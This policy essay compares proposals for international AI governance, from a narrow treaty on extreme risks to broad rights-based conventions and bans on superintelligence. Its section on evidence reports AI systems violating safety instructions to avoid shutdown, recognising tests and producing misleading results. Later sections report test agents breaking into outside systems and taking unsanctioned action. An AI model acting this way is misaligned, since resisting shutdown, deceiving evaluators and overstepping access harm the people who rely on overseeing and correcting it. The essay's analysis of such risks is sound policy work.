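The prospect of a shared loss gives states a reason to agree, but they can still be tempted to cheat. Suppose two rival countries could each gain $100 billion by skipping safety tests and releasing their models sooner. Each country that skips adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them $6 trillion, an expected loss of $60 billion apiece. A country is therefore $40 billion better off if it skips the tests, whatever its rival does. But if both skip, each gains $100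 billion and loses an expected $120 billion, which leaves it $20 billion worse off than if both had kept the tests. An agreement can prevent this outcome, provided each country can tell whether the other is complying.

The result depends on how likely governments think a catastrophe is. If the catastrophe would cost each country $12 trillion, each would keep the tests in its own interest and the treaty would add little. If one government thinks that skipping the tests adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, it expects to lose $12 billion when both skip, and it will prefer the race. The two governments therefore need roughly similar estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, as well as agreement that it would be terrible.

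The premise of shared loss is also a poor fit for some of the dangers the Compact covers. Successful cyber attacks and influence campaigns benefit someone, often a government. The argument is strongest for loss of control over AI and for pathogens that nobody can confine to an enemy.

### A short list and a limited mandate

A broad treaty has to settle questions that divide governments on principle. It would have to define lawful surveillance to cover privacy, and acceptable speech to cover harmful content. China and the European Union are unlikely to agree on either definition, and neither would want to rewrite its laws to suit the other. The Compact would not require them to, because national systems would "remain intact", according to ICT4Peace's summary, while states share safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities.

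Large-scale manipulation is the exception, because testing a model for it would require governments to distinguish propaganda from ordinary persuasion, which would reopen the argument about speech. The Compact partly avoids this problem because its outright prohibitions don't cover manipulation.

Negotiators should also be able to finish a short agenda sooner. Suppose each subject has a 90 per cent chance of winning every essential government's consent, and that failure on one subject sinks the whole treaty. A treaty covering four subjects would then have about a 66 per cent chance of success, and one covering twelve about 28 per cent. This calculation exaggerates the disadvantage of a broad treaty, because governments can trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another. It fits a negotiation in which every government is prepared to walk away over the subject it likes least.

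A treaty on frontier models could also start with fewer governments than a broad one. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) attributes 59 notable AI models in 2025 to American institutions, 35 to Chinese institutions and 13 to the rest of the world. It also reports that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 per cent. The American and Chinese governments therefore have authority over most of the activity that a narrow treaty would regulate. A broad treaty would affect publishers, workers and schools in nearly every country.

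Finally, supporters say a limited mandate would protect against a world regulator. According to GCSP's article, the Strategic Foresight Group wants the compute threshold to stay tied to the four listed risks so it does not become a licence for "sweeping global regulation". If the treaty has a closed list of dangers and each state must ratify any addition, a government can refuse a new demand by pointing to the text. A phrase such as "and other severe risks" would remove that protection.

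Even a treaty with a closed list can cover more developers over time if its compute threshold stays fixed. Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million today and the price halves every two years. After ten years the same run would cost about $3 million, and a rule written for a few giant companies would cover universities and small firms. Periodic review could raise the threshold, but whoever conducts the review would have real power over the treaty's reach. GCSP's article also argues that international regimes usually start narrow and grow, which a government worried about a world regulator might take as a warning.

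### How good the evidence is

The scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 has 40 members, including experts from the United States, China and Russia, who serve in a personal capacity. In July 2026 the panel warned that the gap between fast-improving AI capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results.

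This is good evidence that developers cannot yet guarantee control, but much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. The panel does not estimate a probability. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, was careful on this point in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), describing what science "currently cannot guarantee". The absence of a guarantee is enough to persuade someone who puts the burden of proof on developers, but not a government that wants to see a likely path to disaster before it gives up an advantage.

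Outside the laboratory, the best-documented cases in the United Nations report are often not extreme risks but harms such as sexual deepfakes, criminals' use of AI in cyber attacks, and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs. Supporters of a narrow treaty can reply that a catastrophe that allows no second try will have no record of earlier cases. The panel calls the broader problem an "evidence dilemma": by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late to act on it. Real incidents have started to provide some evidence. In the month the panel reported, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

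The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. The Strategic Foresight Group's evidence is about writing laboratory protocols, but a person with a good protocol still has to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. A trial of that size can miss a modest effect, but the result is evidence that those models had not turned beginners into competent laboratory workers.

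Newer models may be different. One study cited by the UN panel found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that pace held from mid-2025 to December 2026, the tasks would now be between five and 19 times as long. This trend doesn't show how much biological risk has grown, because laboratory work requires different skills from programming. Developers have nevertheless become more cautious. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower danger threshold, which concerns help with chemical or biological weapons that already exist.

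Anthropic has a higher threshold for novel weapons, and judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. These judgements cannot replace a repeat of the laboratory trial with current models, but they do mean that the null result from mid-2025 is a poor guide to what a novice could do with AI help at the end of 2026.

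### The call for red lines

Like the Compact, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes a short list of prohibitions. It appeared during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and its lead organisers are Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety. Its signatories urged governments to reach a robustly enforced agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, the organisers proposed a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent oversight body.

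The organisers' reasoning resembles the Strategic Foresight Group's: they describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, because even rivals want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. The call started with more than 200 prominent supporters and later passed 300, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their support is some evidence that American and Chinese experts share the concern, though none of them can commit a government.

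The organisers do not endorse any particular red line, and their examples extend well beyond extreme risks. They suggest bans on AI control of nuclear launches, but also on mass surveillance, chatbots that pretend to be human, and hidden manipulation of children. Each of the last three has supporters who would regret losing it, and some have powerful opponents. Gizmodo doubted that the United States would sign, citing reports that American intelligence officials were annoyed with AI companies for refusing to let their tools be used for domestic surveillance. A proposal that includes surveillance loses much of the diplomatic advantage of a short list.

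The call will almost certainly miss its deadline. On 23 November 2026, with just over five weeks left, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, and gave them a year to do it. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted a shared understanding of the risks, credible independent evaluation of powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Compact's sponsors want much the same things.

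Governments have moved some way in this direction. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). But testing is a different kind of rule from a red line. A government can require every developer to test its models without agreeing with other governments on which results would make a model unacceptable.

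### What the AI summits should cover

A more modest way to narrow the agenda would be to use the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. Shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) compared three options for the summits' scope in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. The summits could return to the safety of advanced AI alone, as at Bletchley. They could cover advanced AI's benefits as well as its risks, as at Seoul in 2024. Or they could follow the French plan and include subjects such as the future of work and culture, whether or not the most capable models were involved.

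Velasco and colleagues thought a clear scope would help avoid duplication, attract participants and speed up progress. They were wary of the French approach because it could draw the summits into wider disputes, such as those over social media, and bring in a much larger group of technology companies. They believed no other forum was devoted to the most capable systems.

Velasco and colleagues recommended two tracks rather than the narrowest option alone, which some governments might see as too focused on the dangers. In the first, a core group would negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading companies taking part. They suggested 15 countries and the European Union for this group. In the second, a larger group of countries would discuss how AI could serve the public. Political declarations would concentrate on the first track. They acknowledged the criticism that this might divide AI governance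 artificially, but thought the particular challenges of advanced AI justified a separate track.

The suggested core group includes China and the United States but no country in Africa or Latin America. This limited membership makes the group easier to manage, but most of the countries that would suffer from a catastrophe would have no part in negotiating the safeguards. The second track lets them discuss benefits, which may be what many of them want most, but it gives them no say over the risks.

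Two documents from November 2026 show that even meetings about AI safety are hard to confine to that subject. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the participating governments describe the risks of frontier models as "inherently global", but they also want advanced AI to be useful and "widely available to all". Later that month, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety, where Guterres made his appeal. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The summit's formal call to action, as Xinhua describes it, asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

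## The case for broad international rules

Supporters of broad rules think a request for AI investment belongs even at a summit about safety, because many governments have more pressing worries about AI than a model that escapes its developer's control. Few of these supporters deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, said in 2024 that ungoverned AI poses an existential risk to humanity. Speaking for The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, she asked for binding, globally agreed rules instead of voluntary deals between companies and a few nations.

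### Harms that already cross borders

In March 2026 Robinson and 15 others signed The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. They wrote that militaries are putting commercial AI into weapons too early, that AI enables mass surveillance and discrimination and spreads political misinformation, and that data centres are draining water reserves in drought-hit areas. They argued that AI safety "must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact".

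The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the scientists best known for warning about loss of control over AI. Others came from countries with no frontier developer, including Juan Manuel Santos, the former president of Colombia, and Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology. Their agreement shows that people who fear a catastrophe can also want broad rules, though not what they would give up first if they had to choose in a negotiation.

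A harm that occurs in many countries justifies international rules only if those countries can't easily prevent it on their own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI-generated sexual images of children. Whether a model will produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer decides in one country, but people can make the images wherever the model is available. Kenya, for example, can prosecute a user in Nairobi but has much less power to make an American company retrain its model.

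The case is less clear for discrimination, because a government can regulate the local employer or bank that uses a biased system. But the equality committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, warns that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge". To challenge the decision, a rejected job applicant may need records that only a foreign supplier has.

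Economic harm can cross borders too. If an AI service replaces call-centre workers in Manila, the Philippines loses their wages and income tax while the profits go to a company abroad. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that countries without a frontier developer suffer AI's disruption and capture few of its gains. However, Leicht does not support a broad treaty and thinks these countries should concentrate on how people use AI within their own borders.

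Nobody has a good measure of how large the present harms are. Schwab and colleagues cite a database that recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) uses a different source and gives more than 7,900 for 2024, up from about 400 in 2019. The two counts for 2024 differ more than thirtyfold, so they can't be measuring the same thing, and both probably rise when journalists pay more attention to AI.

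### How ordinary failures can become extreme ones

Supporters of broad rules also doubt that governments can prevent catastrophes while ignoring the conditions that produce them. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body whose report had contributors from several continents, points out that power grids, transport, banks and communications increasingly rely on AI components. A fault in one can spread to the others. An ordinary security weakness can become catastrophic if someone exploits it in a system that a whole country depends on.

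In the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Duncan Cass-Beggs and three colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, describe how people could lose control gradually, as companies and governments hand over one job after another to AI systems that do it faster and more cheaply. Each system might pass every safety test, in which case a treaty that restricted only models found to be dangerous would not apply to any of them.

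Recent accidents partly support the argument. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Anthropic's incidents involved an ordinary engineering mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company's models had instructions describing a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into outside systems. More careful engineering might have prevented this, but it would not have fixed the models, which Anthropic found had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

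Market concentration is harder to judge. If most hospitals use the same two models, a single flaw can affect nearly all of them, and a government may hesitate to punish a company it can't do without. But inspectors could more easily watch five frontier developers than five hundred.

The argument about causes therefore justifies some extra rules, such as security standards and legal liability for developers. It gives little support for copyright rules, which have no obvious connection to an epidemic or an escaped model. A narrow treaty could also address some of the causes itself. The Compact, for example, would require developers to protect their models' weights.

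### What a short list offers other countries

A list of extreme risks reflects the fears of those who write it. Schwab and colleagues credit Okolo and Raji (2026) with documenting, in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, how international AI governance has sidelined the priorities of countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the traditional centres of power. For many governments, these priorities include computing power, skills and models that work in local languages. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* cites 2023 figures showing that 37 per cent of people in Africa used the internet, compared with 91 per cent in Europe.

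Under a narrow treaty, a country such as Ghana might have to check imported models, report incidents and train inspectors. It would gain protection from an engineered epidemic, but it would get most of that protection even if it stayed out, because preventing an epidemic protects members and non-members alike. Ghana would have a better reason to sign if the treaty also offered something that only members receive, such as computing time or early access to a vaccine-design model.

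A broad agenda can also make a deal easier. A government that worries little about loss of control might accept reporting duties in return for computing power, and governments with frontier developers might provide it to close a gap in the safeguards. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* mentions a possible source of money, the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away all profits above a very high level, such as one per cent of world output (currently more than $1 trillion a year). Cass-Beggs and colleagues think companies will more readily make and keep such promises if asked before anybody has earned the money.

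Trading concessions for signatures can make a treaty harder to reach, because every government can bring its own demands. The World Internet Conference complains of export controls and "technological blockades". If India can ask for access to models in exchange for its signature, China can ask for an end to American restrictions on chips, and the United States might prefer no treaty to accepting that demand.

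People in the Global South also disagree about what to ask for. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, reject the assumption that more access to AI is desirable in itself, and ask who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads through poorer countries. They want mandatory disclosure, accountability for companies and governments, and enforceable red lines. A health minister who wants cheap diagnostic models and an activist who wants to keep police surveillance out could both oppose a narrow treaty for nearly opposite reasons.

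### The Council of Europe convention

The first binding international treaty on AI already contains broad rules. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The treaty is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Suppose a city uses AI to help decide who receives housing benefit. Under the Council of Europe (2024) treaty, the state must ensure that officials document the system if it could significantly affect human rights. Rejected applicants must have enough information to contest the decision, and somewhere to complain. The state must also assess and monitor the risks, require tests before first use "where appropriate", and consider banning any use it finds incompatible with human rights. It must give an independent body the power and resources to oversee these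 duties, and report to the other parties within two years of joining.

The rules for private companies are looser. A government can apply the convention's obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose direct application and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

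Some of the convention's exemptions cover the activities that most worry supporters of the Compact. The convention does not apply to national defence, which includes AI in nuclear command. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. It also generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could argue that this exception brings experiments with a model capable of escaping under the convention, but the drafters did not have escapes in mind, and a reluctant government could argue the opposite.

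In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, reviews the available negotiating documents and concludes that the negotiations lowered the level of protection. Critics of broad treaties would predict this, but a narrow treaty could be weakened in the same way if it asked governments to restrain their own armed forces.

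By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

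Very few countries in the Global South have taken part in the convention. Five Latin American countries helped negotiate the text, as Okolo and Raji note, but only Uruguay has signed it. No African state took part in the negotiations. Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting committee as observers in 2025, after the Council of Europe had adopted the text. Covering many subjects evidently does not guarantee that a wide range of countries will help write a treaty. The convention also offers no computing power or money for development, so it is a poor test of whether those benefits would attract more members.

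Schwab and colleagues found a different gap when they mapped AI rules in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. The convention gives its signatories no duty aimed specifically at general-purpose models. National rules did not fill the gap. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the study are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated. (The study leaves out the United States, China and all military AI.)

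The Council of Europe's answer to the first finding is that it made the convention technology-neutral so that the text would not become obsolete as the technology changed. A duty to prevent harm to human rights applies whether the harm comes from a simple scoring formula or a frontier model. A treaty written in 2019 around that year's systems would not have covered chatbots. The preamble also allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, and the parties' regular conference can consider additions.

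This is a good argument for the convention as a foundation, but a less persuasive one for it as protection against extreme risks, because a neutral duty lets each government decide whether a frontier model needs special tests. Two parties could comply fully with the convention and reach opposite answers. An additional instrument could settle the question, but the states that wanted it would have to negotiate it, and the defence exemption would probably be the hardest part to reopen.

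### The EU AI Act as a model

The EU will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act of 2024, the best-known comprehensive AI law. The Act bans some practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, including those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and requires labels for some AI-generated content. It adds few rules for most other uses.

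A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes the extra rules and monitoring for models that pose systemic risks. A compute threshold helps determine which models these are. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act therefore contains something like a narrow safety agreement within a much broader law, although it excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

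The rules take effect in stages. The bans began to apply in February 2025, followed in August 2025 by the duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can be fined from August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the original text, most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these two sets of rules until as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Leicht thinks the law has faltered through repeated delays.

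The EU's duties on frontier developers began on schedule, while its rules for hiring, credit and medical devices ran into trouble because technical standards were late. A broad law therefore need not delay its most urgent provisions. But the EU has a parliament, courts and a single market to help it complete the rest, and treaty negotiators would have none of these.

Advocates of comprehensive laws hope that companies will follow the EU's AI rules everywhere, as many did with its data protection law. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether this will happen. Christoph argues that AI developers can sell the same model worldwide and supply the full safety paperwork only in Europe. The data protection law, by contrast, required companies to rebuild their data systems, so keeping a second, weaker system made little sense. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's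 code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much.

Both could be right about different rules. A company can easily write a risk assessment for German customers alone. But if it has to train a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, it will probably keep that training for customers elsewhere. So the EU may have the most influence abroad on extreme risks and the least on the ordinary harms that supporters of broad rules most want to address. Those harms would then have a greater need for a treaty.

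### What the United Nations process has produced

The United Nations has the widest membership, but its rules are the weakest. World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as part of a General Assembly resolution. It covers digital access, data and human rights online as well as AI, and is not legally binding. Its main results for AI are the scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy.

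The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, which overlapped with the launch of the Compact in the same city. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than half of the written suggestions submitted beforehand came from Asia and Africa, a great improvement on the Council of Europe's negotiations. According to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*, Secretary-General António Guterres described at the opening an experiment on societies "without a plan, and without consent".

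The Dialogue produced a summary by its two chairs, but no treaty or new duties. The chairs saw convergence in four areas. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists among them AI's promise for development, provided countries build their own capacity rather than just gain access, and the persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills. Delegates can endorse both of these points without deciding who will pay to build that capacity or close those gaps.

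*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) had proposed a firmer plan, with a roadmap to rank the priorities and turn them into practical steps. Aneja and Gupta credit the meeting with bringing subjects long confined to activists into a high-level forum. But they note that it largely left out AI in warfare and domestic surveillance, and seldom identified the companies and governments responsible for harms. They also note that the United States stayed away or at the edges, and argue that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments.

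They want the next session, in New York in May 2027, to separate questions that need more debate from harms that researchers have already documented, and to set clear expectations about those harms. They would also like the UN to help governments with procurement standards and incident reports. The Compact would use both tools, but for a much shorter list of dangers.

### A broad convention with a safety protocol

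CIGI's proposal is meant to keep the breadth of the UN process without delaying urgent work until the whole process is finished. States would first sign a framework convention to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks, and make legitimate decisions about its future. Cass-Beggs and colleagues sketch nine possible protocols under it, on subjects including access to AI, concentrated power, military use and extremely persuasive AI. To save time, the convention might create little more than a conference of its members and leave other institutions to the protocols.

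They would negotiate the protocol on public safety early, for much the same reasons the Compact's supporters give, and because the danger might arrive within a few years. But they want work on the other subjects to continue at the same time.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* divides AI systems into four tiers for the safety protocol:

- **Negligible risk to global safety.** States need no common restrictions and can regulate these systems, or not, as they wish.
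- **Manageable risk.** Everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence. National authorities can issue it, but they follow common standards, which might include outside evaluations and strong protection for the weights.
- **Tolerable risk.** Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system, so that rival companies and countries have no race in which to cut corners.
- **Unacceptable risk.** Nobody may develop the system until safety methods improve enough to bring the risk down.

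A biased hiring program would normally be in the lowest tier, however many people it harmed, because the tiers are based only on danger to global public safety. International rules for it would require another protocol. For the most dangerous projects, the proposal is much stricter than the Compact's "light" regulation, because American and Chinese companies would have to give those projects up to a laboratory they did not control.

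The borders between the tiers depend on numbers that nobody can yet calculate well. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention nuclear power regulation as a possible guide. Nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. That limit would be far too lenient for the worst AI risks. If a system had a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing a billion people, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year. A limit of one in a billion would reduce the expected toll to one death a year, but no test now available could show that a frontier model met it. The proposal allows for a stricter limit because it calls for restrictions in proportion to both likelihood and severity, but it relies on future science to measure the risks.

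Supporters of broad rules would take a political risk by agreeing to a safety protocol first. Once the United States and China had that protocol, they might lose interest in protocols on access and benefit-sharing, and other countries would have used up their bargaining power. Negotiators could guard against this by making the agreements depend on each other. For example, the safety duties of countries without frontier developers could begin only when a fund for computing power has received its first payments. That would give poorer countries the assurance they want, but a dispute over the fund could then delay inspections or incident reports that everyone considers urgent.

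## The case for a treaty that stops dangerous AI development

The strictest tier in the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* covers systems that nobody may build until safety methods improve. Some researchers and politicians would put nearly all new frontier models in that tier today. They want a treaty as narrow as the Compact or narrower, but with much stricter duties, because they think checks on a finished model come too late.

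Supporters of such a treaty mainly fear *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building it with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States draft a treaty to prevent this.

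### Why tests before release may come too late

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer that tests only after training may therefore discover a dangerous ability once the model already exists. From then on, governments have to control everyone who might run the model as well as everyone who might train another. The Compact's second key would restrain the developer only at release, when governments would already face this harder problem.

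The tests are also unreliable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet act as a "certification" that a system is safe. Small changes to the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably, and testers can't anticipate every way a model might cause harm.

Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task, so most put it lower. But a 1 per cent chance of extinction would still mean 80 million expected deaths, so the case for drastic action doesn't depend on the higher figure.

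The case for a treaty depends on whether a treaty would work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that Yudkowsky and Soares argue much less fully for two claims than they do for the danger itself: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. Someone could accept everything their book says about the danger and still prefer another remedy.

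A halt nevertheless has wide support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. About 68,000 people had signed by the end of the year, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

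By September 2026, there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and Britain (Perrigo 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American ban would be permanent (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Senator Bernie Sanders also urged President Trump to negotiate "the deal of the century" with President Xi, a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Sanders 2026).

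These supporters differ on what to ban. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence for their treaty as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The summary of Sanders and Casar's American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes AI that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models on sale at the end of 2026 arguably already meet this broader definition. A treaty that adopted it could require companies to destroy products that millions of people use.

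### Where each proposal would stop development

In 2023, Miotti and Akash Wasil made an early attempt to draft a treaty that would halt dangerous AI development. It would require developers to have safeguards for any system above 10²¹ operations and ban them from building any above 10²⁴. It would also ban human-level AI, however little compute it used. The treaty would take effect once any two countries had ratified it. Members would meet in Geneva every year to review the limits, which Miotti and Wasil expected to fall as algorithms improved. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) still called for an immediate ban instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

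Scher and colleagues also set their ban at 10²⁴ operations, although they cite evidence that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 2025 would produce a model about as capable as a run nine times larger in 2023. Their limit is still low, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. The Compact's suggested threshold is at least a hundred times higher, and a model that crossed it would be tested rather than banned.

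A developer training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to hand over its training code and give inspectors access to its data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller training runs would need no permission. Companies could keep running the models they already had, but could not train them for more than 10²³ further operations.

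Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with no fixed ban. Government AI safety institutes would choose a compute threshold, and developers above it would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. The institutes would test each model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure the developer paused. The rules would ideally cover military models too, and an international laboratory would not be exempt.

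This treaty is the closest to the Compact, but it adds tests during training and a clear consequence for failure. Its weakness is that it depends on evaluators' judgement. Scholefield and colleagues accept that evaluation is an immature science, and that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. In that case, China would have to trust an American institute's verdict on an American model. Scholefield and colleagues also disagree with Miotti and Wasil about an international laboratory, which Miotti and Wasil's companion proposal would have allowed to exceed the limit.

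The Future of Life Institute's demands of September 2026 are for national laws. Its president, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked every country to do four things immediately:

- license AI systems both before development and before release, with companies having to guarantee that they are safe and controllable
- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if it is significant
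- halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI
- shut companies out of the market if they can't meet basic safety requirements

The last demand is a strict form of the demand-side governance in the Compact. The institute is a partner in the Compact project and evidently considers it compatible with much stronger measures. The third demand is the hardest to turn into law, because programmers at AI companies already use models to write code, and a legislature would have to decide how much help from models counts as self-improvement.

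| Proposal | Threshold (operations) | What happens above it | Limits on research | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Compact | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ suggested | Tests before release; two keys for the most dangerous models | None in the outline | Not specified |
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²¹ and 10²⁴ | Safeguards, then a ban | None | Six months' notice |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Set by safety institutes | Audits; a pause if the risk is unacceptable | None | Not specified |
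| Scher and colleagues | 10²² and 10²⁴ | Joint approval, then a ban | Broad ban on work that advances general AI | Twelve months' notice, and giving up large chip clusters |
| Aguirre | None | Licences before development and release | Halt to recursive self-improvement | Not applicable |

### What a full halt would involve

If algorithms improve threefold each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match a present-day run of 10²⁶ in a little over four years. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven.

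The treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach work in the prohibited categories. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. This line would be hard to draw. A biologist who found a cheaper way to train a protein model could break the rules by publishing it, because the same method might also make chatbots cheaper to train.

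Governments would also have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could perform 10²² operations in a week, but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into larger data centres and use them remotely. The draft gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster, but an appendix allows two years to find the smallest, which seems more realistic.

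Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips from members without special permission. If sanctions and diplomacy failed to stop a country that was developing superintelligence, members could sabotage its data centres, seize its chips or bomb them. Other members would agree not to retaliate or treat such an attack as aggression. The Compact has nothing comparable. But a country that never joined would have made no promise not to retaliate, and if it had nuclear weapons, an airstrike on it could start a nuclear war.

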